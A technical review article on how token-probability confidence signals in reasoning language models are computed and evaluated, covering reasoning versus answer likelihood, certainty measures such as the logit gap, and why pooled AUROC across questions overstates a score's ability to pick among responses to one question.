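# Calibration and predictive value of confidence signals in reasoning models

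## Confidence signals and what they are asked to predict

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. A confidence signal is a number that accompanies the answer and should track whether the answer is right. The easiest signals to obtain are scores that combine the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text it wrote, provided those probabilities are accessible. Such scores can be used to pick the best of several attempts, stop an unpromising attempt early, or withhold an answer. But the probability of a string of text is different from the probability that the string is true. Findings on how well the first can stand in for the second vary with the model, the task and the part of the output being scored.

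### Token probabilities

A language model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that produces text. The model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far and computes a number for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.97, with the remaining 0.03 spread over tens of thousands of others. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the cycle until it picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

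The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, which is called sampling. One different token near the start can change everything after it, so the same model can give different solutions and answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 256 responses to every question as its baseline. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) switched the randomness off, so that each model always took its most probable token and gave one response per question. One response per question is enough to study which answers to trust, but not which of several attempts to keep.

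The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Multiplying many numbers below 1 quickly produces a tiny result, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of a certain event is 0, and less probable events have more negative values. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 becomes −4.6.

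### The reasoning trace and the final answer

The intermediate text is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. Reasoning traces "really are just text", according to the software developer Armin Ronacher. The model writes the trace into a scratchpad before its answer, and markers let the software separate the two. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for the trace. The final-answer tokens are the few that state the result, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Many models also write a short, presentable solution after the trace, and this summary contains the final answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore score three regions (reasoning, summary and answer), and the summary and answer regions overlap.

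Write x for the question, r for the trace and y for the final answer. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole response into two factors, and in logarithms the factors become terms of a sum:

log p(r,y|x) = log p(r|x) + log p(y|r,x)

The first term is the reasoning likelihood, the log-probability the model assigned to its trace given the question. The second is the answer likelihood, the log-probability of the answer given the question and the trace. Ong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use this sum to select answers in *PiCSAR*, where they call the two terms "reasoning confidence" and "answer confidence".

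The two terms can disagree. This toy example uses invented probabilities. A model is sampled twice on the question "What is 2 + 3 × 4?", and each time it writes a three-token trace and a one-token answer.

| | Sample A (right) | Sample B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| First trace token | "Multiply", 0.60 | "Add", 0.30 |
| Second trace token | "first:", 0.90 | "first:", 0.80 |
| Third trace token | "12", 0.90 | "5", 0.90 |
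| Reasoning likelihood | log 0.486 = −0.72 | log 0.216 = −1.53 |
| Answer token | "14", 0.95 | "20", 0.97 |
| Answer likelihood | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Sum of the two | −0.77 | −1.56 |

Sample B has the higher answer likelihood. The model added first and got 5, so it only had to multiply by 4, which made 20 the likely next token. The mistake was in the first token of the trace, which only the reasoning likelihood includes.

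The answer likelihood can mislead in another way, which *TrAC* (2026) illustrates with a small piece of algebra. The trace divides both sides of an equation by 3 and reaches x − 2 = 8, after which the model returns 8 as its answer. The correct value is 10. Yet 8 may well have a high token probability, because it already stands in the trace as a valid intermediate result. In this example the trace is sound and the answer is wrong, so a high reasoning likelihood would be no help either. (*TrAC* proposes asking again, by appending a cue such as "The final answer is" to the finished trace and checking whether the model still gives 8.)

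The reasoning likelihood penalizes unusual wording, even when the reasoning is correct. A trace that opened with "Times before plus" would be just as correct as sample A but would probably score lower, only because the phrase is rarer. The likelihood also penalizes length. A trace of 1,000 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each has a log-probability of about −105, or a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴⁶. That is not a plausible estimate of the chance that the answer is right, but the likelihood can still be useful for comparing traces if the comparison accounts for length.

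### Signals that do not come from token probabilities

Three other families of signal are alternatives to token probabilities. Verbalised confidence is a probability of being right that the model writes in words or digits when prompted for one. Agreement among samples is the share of several responses to the same question that reach the same answer. The third family is classifiers, often called probes, that researchers train to predict correctness from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.

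The signals differ a good deal in how much compute they need. Agreement needs several full responses per question, which takes a lot of compute when each one runs to thousands of tokens. A probe can need very little. The one in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reads the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. The literature has no settled ranking of the families of signals. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects earlier comparisons, some favouring verbalised confidence, some token probabilities and some agreement, and reports that the best family can change with the measurement method, even when the answers stay the same.

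### Discrimination and calibration

Part of the disagreement arises because a "good" score can mean two things. A score has good discrimination if it ranks correct responses above incorrect ones. It has good calibration if its values match how often responses are correct, so that responses scored at 70% are right 70% of the time.

If a model is right half the time, a score that gives 0.99 to every correct response and 0.98 to every incorrect one discriminates perfectly, since a threshold between the two values separates right from wrong without error. But the score is badly calibrated, because it averages 98.5% while the model's accuracy is 50%. A score of 0.5 for every response from the same model would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which responses to keep.

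Real confidence signals can also differ in calibration while separating correct from incorrect responses almost equally well. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with verbalised confidence on 3,020 forecasts by a language model. Their AUROCs (the chance that a random correct response scores above a random incorrect one) were 0.756 and 0.758. But verbalised confidence was too high in the upper half of the scale. Forecasts that the model put at 0.93 were correct 70% of the time, and those it put at 0.75 were correct only 44% of the time. The expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.093 for verbalised confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

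Khanmohammadi and colleagues found the same split between discrimination and calibration in a larger study of 347,496 reasoning traces from six models on medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. The estimator with the best discrimination was not the best calibrated, and tuning estimators for discrimination alone often produced very poor calibration. Their best AUROC was 0.672, well below what one would want for deciding which medical answers a doctor need not check.

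Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. If a score ranks answers well, one can measure how often the answers in each range of scores are right and relabel the scale to match. Relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order cannot improve the ranking.

### What people use the signals for

The simplest use of a confidence signal is choosing among sampled responses. In best-of-N selection, one samples N responses to a question, scores each and keeps the highest-scoring one. Ong and colleagues do this with the sum of reasoning likelihood and answer likelihood, often with only six samples. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes the most common answer among several samples and needs no score. Other methods combine the two by giving each response a vote with a weight equal to its score.

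These procedures can disagree even when the score ranks the responses perfectly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four responses give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while a fifth is correct and scores 2. Best-of-N selection picks the correct response, but majority voting picks the wrong answer by 4 votes to 1, and weighted voting picks it by 4 to 2. The accuracy of a voting scheme is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the score it uses.

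Confidence can also be used to reduce computation. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) samples 512 traces per question and, in its strictest setting, counts votes from only the most confident tenth, about 51 traces. It also stops generating a trace when confidence drops partway through. Zhou and colleagues use the confidence of the opening tokens to decide how many responses to generate for each question. Combined with weighted voting, this cut the number of generated tokens by 82.4% compared with a fixed 256 responses, while accuracy rose from 78.71% to 79.54%.

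A system can also abstain, replying "I do not know" when the score falls below a threshold, as Xia and colleagues describe. Some developers use confidence as the reward in training, so that the model learns to produce more of the responses it was confident in. This requires no answer key, but it will also reinforce any wrong responses that have high scores.

Different uses require different properties of the score. Best-of-N selection compares responses to one question, so the score must discriminate among those responses but need not be calibrated. The same is true of a training reward that compares responses to a single prompt. Abstention compares responses to different questions, and a score can work fairly well for this just by reflecting which questions are hard for the model. Calibration does matter if the user wants a particular guarantee, such as at least 90% of the answers given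 being right, because the threshold must then correspond to an actual probability of being correct. Zhou and colleagues center their study on the distinction between comparing questions and comparing responses, because a score that is good at telling easy questions from hard ones may be of little use for picking the right response to a hard one.

### Why the evidence comes from open-weight models

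Computing a reasoning likelihood requires the trace and the probability of every token in it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide both. The leading commercial models mostly provide neither. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning tokens and shows developers a summary. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets developers call Claude models through OpenAI's software ignores requests for log-probabilities and omits the model's thinking, though Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of it. On Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether the absence of log-probabilities was a bug. The reply was that the absence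 was intended and that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can return the full reasoning trace separately from the final answer, which the company's hosted models do not offer. OpenAI explains how to do this in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Zhou and colleagues study the 20-billion-parameter version alongside models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 4 families.

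Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models of up to about 32 billion parameters, answering mathematics and science questions with checkable answers. The strongest models may well behave differently, and outside researchers currently have few ways to check this with these scores.

### Three open questions

Within those limits, the first question is whether the reasoning trace, the final-answer tokens, or some stretch of either best predicts a correct answer. The toy example with 2 + 3 × 4 gives a reason to expect the trace to be the best predictor, though the algebra example gives a reason to doubt it.

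A confidence score can look predictive simply because easy questions tend to produce both confident traces and correct answers. A comparison that mixes easy and hard questions therefore does not show whether the score distinguishes good attempts from bad ones on the same question.

The third is about cause. A correlation between confidence and correctness does not show whether the score responds to the logic of the reasoning steps or only to how familiar they look, or whether the steps influence the answer that follows them. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), describes the science of these chains of thought as still unsettled, even after models have used them to solve research problems in mathematics.

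## How token probabilities become a score for a trace or an answer

A model produces a probability distribution for each token, so scoring a 10,000-token trace means reducing 10,000 distributions to a single number. This requires deciding what to compute at each token, which tokens to include, and how to combine the results. Researchers make different choices but often call the result "confidence", and these choices can change which of two traces scores higher.

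### What to compute at each token

The most direct quantity is the log-probability of each token the model wrote. The sum of these over the trace is the reasoning likelihood. The alternatives measure token certainty, which is how concentrated the whole distribution was at each position, regardless of which token the sampler picked.

The table below applies five measures to two invented token positions, using a model with a four-token vocabulary. At position 1, two tokens, say "so" and "therefore", split nearly all the probability. At position 2, one token has a probability of 85% and the other three have 5% each. In the formulas, p₀ is the largest probability, p₁ the second largest, and so on. For all five measures, a higher value means more certainty.

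| Measure | Formula | Position 1: 0.50, 0.499, 0.0005, 0.0005 | Position 2: 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-token log-probability | log p(token written) | about −0.69 for either likely token | −0.16 for the favourite, −3.00 for any other |
| Maximum log-probability | log p₀ | −0.69 | −0.16 |
| Negative entropy | Σ pⱼ log pⱼ | −0.70 | −0.59 |
| Self-certainty, top-K form (K = 4) | −(1/K) Σ log pⱼ | 4.15 | 2.29 |
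| Logit gap (k = 3) | log p₀ − log pₖ | 6.91 | 2.83 |

Maximum log-probability and negative entropy favour position 2, while self-certainty and the logit gap favour position 1.

Maximum log-probability is high when one token is much more likely than the others, whether or not the sampler picks it. It is low at position 1 because "so" and "therefore" share the probability, even though the choice between them makes no difference to the reasoning.

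Negative entropy is the average log-probability of a sampled token. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and falls as the probability spreads out. Very unlikely tokens hardly affect it, because the formula multiplies each token's log-probability by its probability. If the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the average negative entropy of a long trace will be close to the average log-probability of its sampled tokens.

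Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities pⱼ, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define it as −(1/V) Σ log(V·pⱼ). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between a uniform distribution and the model's. Most tokens are implausible at any given position, so the score depends mainly on how low their probabilities are, and it rises as those probabilities fall.

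Later work mostly uses the top-K form, which averages over only the K most probable tokens. *Deep Think with Confidence* calls this "token confidence". A higher score means more confidence, even though the score grows as the probabilities in it shrink. The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so when a few tokens hold nearly all of the probability, the rest of the K candidates are nearly impossible and the score is high. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026), which uses K = 20, points out that the score measures how peaked the distribution is, not the likelihood of the sampled token.

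The logit gap is the difference between the logits (the model's scores before softmax) of the most probable token and a lower-ranked one. It equals the difference between their log-probabilities. Zhou and colleagues mostly use the gap between the most probable token and the twentieth. The gap takes little computation, and it ranks traces the same way at any temperature (a setting that divides all logits by a constant), because changing the temperature scales every gap by the same factor. The exact rank of the lower token matters little once it is low enough. When they moved it from third to eleventh, the average AUROC among responses to the same question rose from 0.614 to 0.625, and it barely changed from there to the hundredth.

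The choice between measures matters more. With scores averaged over complete responses, the same kind of AUROC was 0.615 for both the logit gap and self-certainty, compared with 0.532 for negative entropy and 0.528 for maximum log-probability, where 0.5 is chance. This split matches the toy example and suggests that the probabilities of the runner-up tokens contain some information that the top token's probability lacks. For Gemma 4-E4B, however, the four measures were about equally good.

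Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (*TERMINATOR*, 2026) compared top-20 self-certainty with the log-probability of the sampled token over 3,200 traces. They aligned the traces at the point where each first reached its final answer, then averaged them. Both measures spiked at that point but differed elsewhere. The researchers preferred self-certainty because it was less noisy.

These numbers are hard to interpret unless you know the measure and the model. Zhou and colleagues used a separate set of problems to choose a threshold for the average logit gap in a trace's opening. They chose 19.0 for Qwen3-8B and 10.0 for gpt-oss-20b. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found that the threshold needed to keep errors below a chosen rate also varied widely between signals.

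### Which tokens to include

The usual way to combine token scores is to average them over a chosen set of positions, most simply the whole trace. *Deep Think with Confidence* argues that a whole-trace average can hide a local breakdown in the reasoning, since many confident tokens can outweigh a short stretch of uncertain ones.

Suppose a 20,000-token trace has a token confidence of 16 everywhere except in one 2,048-token stretch, where it drops to 8. The whole-trace average is 15.2, only 5% lower than it would be without the drop. A score based only on the worst stretch would be 8.

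*Deep Think with Confidence* therefore slides a window along the trace. For each token it averages the token confidence over the preceding n tokens, with n typically 1,024 or 2,048, so that neighbouring windows overlap almost completely. The trace's score is the average of its least confident window:

lowest group confidence = min over all windows of (1/n) Σ token confidence

The paper uses the minimum on the grounds that sharp drops in confidence, with repeated tokens such as "wait" and "however", tend to come before errors. A longer trace has more windows, and so more chances of a low one. A less extreme variant averages the lowest 10% of windows. Because the windows overlap, these will often come from one or two low-confidence stretches, so the variant differs less from the minimum than it may seem to.

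Using the minimum makes it possible to stop generating a trace early. The minimum can't rise as the trace grows, so once a window falls below a threshold, the final score will be below it too. The method sets the threshold separately for each question, using 16 complete traces that it generates first.

Tail confidence is the average token confidence over the end of a trace, for example the last 2,048 tokens. The argument for it is that a trace can start well and go wrong late, and that the last steps of a mathematical solution matter most for the answer. Histograms in *Deep Think with Confidence* show that the tail and bottom-10% scores separate correct from incorrect traces better than the whole-trace average does. But the histograms draw on 30 competition problems, so part of the separation may come from some problems being harder than others.

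The best window is unclear from the voting results. When the vote counted only the top tenth of traces, tail confidence beat the bottom-10% score for DeepSeek-8B on the HMMT 2025 competition (83.9% against 79.5%), but the bottom-10% score was slightly ahead for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 (90.8% against 89.4%).

A model can also learn the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues train a small neural network to predict whether an answer is right. Its only input is up to 2,048 token confidences from the end of the trace. Learning the rule avoids choosing a window by hand but requires training questions with known answers.

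### Sum or average

The main choice in computing the reasoning likelihood is whether to divide by the number of tokens. Suppose trace A has 50 tokens with a log-probability of −0.20 each and an answer probability of about 0.61, while trace B has 200 tokens with a log-probability of −0.10 each and an answer probability of 0.99.

| | Trace A | Trace B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the trace | −10.00 | −20.00 | A |
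| Average per token | −0.20 | −0.10 | B |
| Answer likelihood | −0.50 | −0.01 | B |
| Sum plus answer likelihood | −10.50 | −20.01 | A |
| Average plus answer likelihood | −0.70 | −0.11 | B |

The sum measures how probable the exact text was. It ranks A higher because A is shorter, even though each of A's tokens was less probable. The average measures how predictable a typical token was, so it ranks B higher.

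The answer likelihood has little effect on a summed score. The model assigns a much lower probability to A's answer than to B's, yet including the answers only reduces A's lead from 10 to 9.51. If one averages the trace first, B leads by 0.59, of which 0.49 comes from the answer. Length normalisation therefore changes how much the answer counts, as well as removing the direct penalty for length.

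The imbalance can be much larger in real traces. Ong and colleagues report that for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on the MATH500 benchmark, the reasoning likelihood averaged −419 for correct responses and −587 for incorrect ones, while the answer likelihood averaged −2.2 and −4.6. A difference of 168 in the reasoning term will usually outweigh a difference of 2.4 in the answer term. Ong and colleagues say that the answer term decides between candidates whose traces are about equally likely. This is reasonable for traces of a few dozen tokens, but near-ties should be rare with thousands of tokens, so the summed score is close to the reasoning likelihood alone.

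They recommend the plain sum as the default because it favours concise reasoning, though neither it nor the averaged version was consistently better in their comparisons.

Length also affects the average. If the model added 100 tokens to trace A at −0.01 each, perhaps by copying out the question, the sum would fall slightly to −11. But the average would rise from −0.20 to −0.07, and A would overtake B even though its reasoning had not improved.

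Kang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the measures they plotted, except self-certainty, gave longer responses higher scores on average. On harder problems, the average log-probability also tended to be higher for responses that contained no answer, many of which had got stuck repeating themselves. Repeated text is very predictable, so its average log-probability is high.

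### Reading off the answer likelihood or forcing an answer

The simplest way to get an answer likelihood is to find the tokens that state the answer in the finished response and combine the log-probabilities they had when the model wrote them. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), a system for reasoning about videos, does this with an answer the model gives before reasoning. This answer is boxed and usually has fewer than ten tokens. If their average log-probability is above a threshold, the system accepts the answer and skips the reasoning. Otherwise the model reasons and answers again.

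The alternative is to append an instruction to the trace that forces the model to answer immediately. Ong and colleagues add a prompt that asks for the final answer and includes five examples. They take the answer from the model's existing response and only compute its probability under the new prompt.

Their reason is that a language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation. Suppose a trace has just reached the result 14. The next token might be "The" with a probability of 0.60, "So" with 0.30 and "14" with 0.01, because the model would normally begin a sentence before repeating the number. The raw probability of "14" is therefore low however settled the result is. After an instruction to give only the answer, "14" might get 0.95. Using the probability of the answer as the model generated it partly avoids this problem, because the model has already written a lead-in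 such as "The final answer is".

Appending an instruction a to force an answer y after the reasoning r changes the score from log p(y|r,x) to log p(y|a,r,x). The chain rule no longer applies, so adding this score to log p(r|x) does not give the log-probability of any text the model produced. The score describes how the model would answer if it had to stop at that point. This may be close to its natural answer if the trace is finished, but in an unfinished trace the instruction rules out any checking or correction the model would have gone on to do.

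The score could also depend on the wording of the instruction. Ong and colleagues tried five wordings with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, and the accuracy of the selected answers stayed between 54.0% and 54.6%. Accuracy also dropped little when they had other models, some much smaller, compute the answer likelihood. I would not take these results as strong evidence that the forced likelihood itself is stable.

 

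Both tests used the summed score, in which the answer term has little weight, so the forced likelihood could have changed a lot without changing which response ranked first.

Early-exit methods force trial answers at successive points in an unfinished trace and stop once the model is confident enough. They differ in how they combine the answer's token probabilities. According to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), DEER takes the ordinary mean of the highest probability at each token of the trial answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), which follows DEER, uses a geometric mean. For a five-token answer with four probabilities of 0.99 and one of 0.80, the ordinary mean is 0.952 and the geometric mean is 0.949, so a threshold of 0.95 would accept the answer under the ordinary mean but reject it under the geometric mean. The probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the five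 probabilities, is 0.77.

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, the first trial answer to score above 0.95 was wrong 44% of the time, averaged over 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Taking the first answer to cross the threshold probably raises this error rate, because a long trace has many points at which a wrong answer could score above 0.95.

### How the type of text affects the average

Some kinds of token are easier to predict than others, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues sorted about 6.6 billion tokens from 660,480 responses by the characters they contained. Punctuation and formatting, mathematical symbols, and digits all had higher average certainty than words, for all five models and all four measures of token certainty. The average logit gap was 14.6 for words, 18.5 for punctuation and formatting, 19.6 for symbols and 23.1 for digits.

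Scores also depended on a token's position within a word, with later tokens scoring higher than the first. In two-token words, the average logit gap rose from 15.1 for the first token to 21.4 for the second. This is likely because the first token largely determines the word, and the rest only complete its spelling.

A trace's average therefore depends partly on its mix of words and digits. With the averages above, a trace of 60% words and 40% digits would score 18.0, and one of 40% words and 60% digits would score 19.7. The second would look more confident even though words and digits have the same average scores in both traces. A solution explained in prose could therefore score lower than one that is mostly arithmetic.

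Leaving out easily predicted tokens does not reliably improve the score. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the first piece of each split word or number, the ranking of responses to the same question improved in 6 to 8 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, depending on the measure. Dropping digits, along with a small group of unclassified tokens, improved it in 8 or 9. The average gains in AUROC were below 0.01 in both cases. Digits may be easy to predict overall but still carry some information about errors, so removing them could discard that information along with the bias.

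Reweighting worked somewhat better. Zhou and colleagues weighted the logit gap equally across four types of token: words, punctuation and formatting, symbols, and digits. This improved the ranking of questions by difficulty for all five models, and the ranking of responses to the same question for four of them, by at most 0.023 in AUROC.

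## Measuring how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones

The AUROCs of 0.615 for the logit gap and 0.528 for maximum log-probability come from comparing responses to the same question. Many published AUROCs also compare responses to different questions, which usually gives a much higher number. The difference can be large enough to change the conclusion.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

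AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct responses scoring above each possible threshold against the share of incorrect responses scoring above it. The area equals the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose a model gives five responses. Three are correct, with scores of 18.2, 17.5 and 16.1, and two are incorrect, with scores of 17.0 and 15.2. Pairing each correct response with each incorrect one gives six pairs.

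| | Incorrect, 17.0 | Incorrect, 15.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 18.2 | correct one higher | correct one higher |
| Correct, 17.5 | correct one higher | correct one higher |
| Correct, 16.1 | incorrect one higher | correct one higher |

The correct response has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the third correct response had scored 17.0, the tie would have counted as half a pair and the AUROC would have been 0.92. A value below 0.5 means that incorrect responses tend to score higher than correct ones.

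### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare measures on different scales, such as logit gaps and entropies.

AUROC also covers all thresholds at once, while a user has to pick one. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a trained confidence head and 0.72 for a language model acting as a judge. At a threshold of 0.5, 95% of the answers that the head accepted were right, compared with 87% for the judge. But the head accepted only 76% of the right answers, while the judge accepted 94%. The judge had a higher F1, a common measure that combines these two percentages, despite its lower AUROC. The better choice depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with reviewing a right one needlessly.

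A high AUROC does not guarantee better decisions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight responses per question. Weighted voting was not reliably better than plain majority voting in any of the 280 combinations, although some of the signals had AUROCs above 0.9. The two methods chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

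Weighting can still help. With 256 responses per question, Zhou and colleagues gained about one percentage point over majority voting by weighting each vote by the confidence near the end of the response. That gain is small for a signal with such high AUROCs, probably in part because voting compares responses to the same question, while those AUROCs mostly compare responses to different questions.

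### Why pooling questions can mislead

Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. The model gets the first question right nine times out of ten, and all ten responses score 1. It gets the second right only once, and all ten score 0. The score can't help choose among responses to either question because they are all tied. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 within each question, but it is 0.9 when all twenty responses are pooled.

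There are ten correct and ten incorrect responses in total, so there are 100 pairs.

| Correct response from | Incorrect response from | Pairs | Scores | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | Second question | 9 × 9 = 81 | 1 against 0 | 81 |
| First question | First question | 9 × 1 = 9 | tied | 4.5 |
| Second question | Second question | 1 × 9 = 9 | tied | 4.5 |
| Second question | First question | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 against 1 | 0 |
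| Total | | 100 | | 90 |

Nearly all of the credit comes from the 81 pairs that combine a correct response to the easy question with an incorrect response to the hard one. Any score that is higher for the easy question ranks the correct response higher in all of those pairs.

The same count gives a general formula. If λ is the share of pairs in which both responses answer the same question, then

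pooled AUROC = λ · A_same + (1 − λ) · A_diff

where A_same is the AUROC over same-question pairs and A_diff is the AUROC over different-question pairs. In the example, λ is 0.18, A_same is 0.5 and A_diff is 81/82, or 0.988.

In real benchmarks λ is much smaller. If every question has the same number of responses, λ cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of questions. This limit is 3.3% for a 30-question AIME competition and 0.5% for GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. A larger benchmark therefore makes the pooled AUROC less informative about choosing among responses to one question. Sampling more responses per question does not help much, because it adds different-question pairs as fast as same-question pairs.

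Khanmohammadi and colleagues had one response per question for each model, so λ is exactly zero. Their best AUROC of 0.672 therefore doesn't show how well a score can choose among several attempts at the same question.

For the logit gap averaged over complete responses, the three quantities that Zhou and colleagues measured were:

| Model | Same question | Different questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
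| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

Different-question pairs made up 99.05% of all pairs on average, so the pooled AUROC is almost identical to the AUROC for different-question pairs alone. Those pairs gave a higher AUROC than same-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure. The difference is clearest for Gemma 4-26B, where the score had a pooled AUROC of 0.763 but did no better than chance among responses to the same question.

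Pooling can also rank two scores in the wrong order. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of this when pooling datasets of unequal difficulty, and the same arithmetic applies to pooling questions. Suppose one score has an AUROC of 0.70 on both same-question and different-question pairs, while another has 0.50 on same-question pairs and 0.85 on different-question pairs. If λ is 1%, their pooled AUROCs are 0.70 and 0.85. The second score looks much better but is useless for best-of-N selection.

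### How far difficulty alone can go

If a score has a high AUROC on pairs of answers to different questions, it may reflect how hard each question is or whether each attempt went well. A score that tracked individual attempts perfectly would also rank these pairs correctly, so the pooled AUROC can't show which of the two the score reflects.

A score can reach a high AUROC by tracking only how difficult each problem is. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, scored each of 192,315 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This score uses neither the trace nor the text of the question, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that earlier papers had reported for probes of a model's activations.

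Bulut then rebuilt one such probe, which reads the activations after only four tokens of output. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers to compare, its average AUROC within a problem was 0.496. The two figures come from different subsets of the responses, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Coding agents show the same pattern. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gave every run of a task the same score, based on how often that task failed. The pooled AUROC was 0.945, while the within-task AUROC was 0.5 by construction. A predictor that observed the runs had a pooled AUROC of 0.686 after five turns, but a within-task AUROC of only 0.543.

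They also simulated monitors of varying quality and found that, under a fixed token budget, stopping a run early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The break-even point will be different for sampled answers to mathematics questions, where the number of tokens needed to restart depends on trace length, but a within-question AUROC of 0.6 may well be too low for some uses.

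### Measuring the two kinds of discrimination separately

The direct remedy is to sample several responses per question, compute an AUROC for each question and average the results. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong drop out because they have no pairs of right and wrong responses to compare. Zhou and colleagues kept 865 of their 1,290 combinations of model and question. Dropping the others does no harm if the aim is to choose among responses, because the choice cannot affect whether the answer is right on those questions.

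The logit gap has a within-question AUROC of 0.615 when every question gets equal weight and 0.583 when every pair of right and wrong responses gets equal weight. Under pair weighting, questions that the model gets right about half the time count most. With 100 responses, a question with 50 right answers has 2,500 pairs, while one with 99 right answers has only 99. The lower pair-weighted figure suggests that the score works better on questions the model gets mostly right or mostly wrong than on evenly balanced ones. Bulut found something similar for a probe trained separately on each problem. Its signal came mostly from three problems with few failures. In two of those, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

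Zhou and colleagues use the concordance index, or C-index, to compare questions. They compute each question's average score and its accuracy, meaning the share of sampled responses that were right. The C-index is the fraction of question pairs with different accuracies in which the question with the higher accuracy also has the higher average score. Suppose three questions have accuracies of 90%, 50% and 10% and average scores of 17, 18 and 15. The scores put the first two questions in the wrong order but the other two pairs in the right order, so the C-index is 2/3. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

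The logit gap had a C-index of 0.740 and a within-question AUROC of 0.615. The comparison somewhat favours the C-index, because averaging over hundreds of responses removes most of the random variation in a single response's score. Questions that a model always or never gets right also raise the C-index, because they are easy to tell apart. On only the questions with mixed results, the C-index fell to 0.666, and its difference from the within-question AUROC was small enough to be due to chance. The logit gap therefore separates hard questions from easy ones better than it separates wrong answers from right ones to the same question, but this is less clear when all the questions are of intermediate difficulty.

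Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) also separate the two kinds of discrimination in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. They average AUROC within problems because voting only compares responses to the same problem. To get their signal, they cut off a trace after 75% of its tokens, let the model finish it again and check whether it reaches the same answer. For gpt-oss-120b on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, correct answers recurred 66.0% of the time and wrong answers 22.3%. The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, which here gives 0.719.

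The baseline token-probability scores were much weaker on these problems. Self-certainty had AUROCs between 0.458 and 0.570 for four of the five models, and tail confidence between 0.494 and 0.583. On easier benchmarks the same scores sometimes did well. For example, tail confidence reached 0.755 for one model on a mathematics competition.

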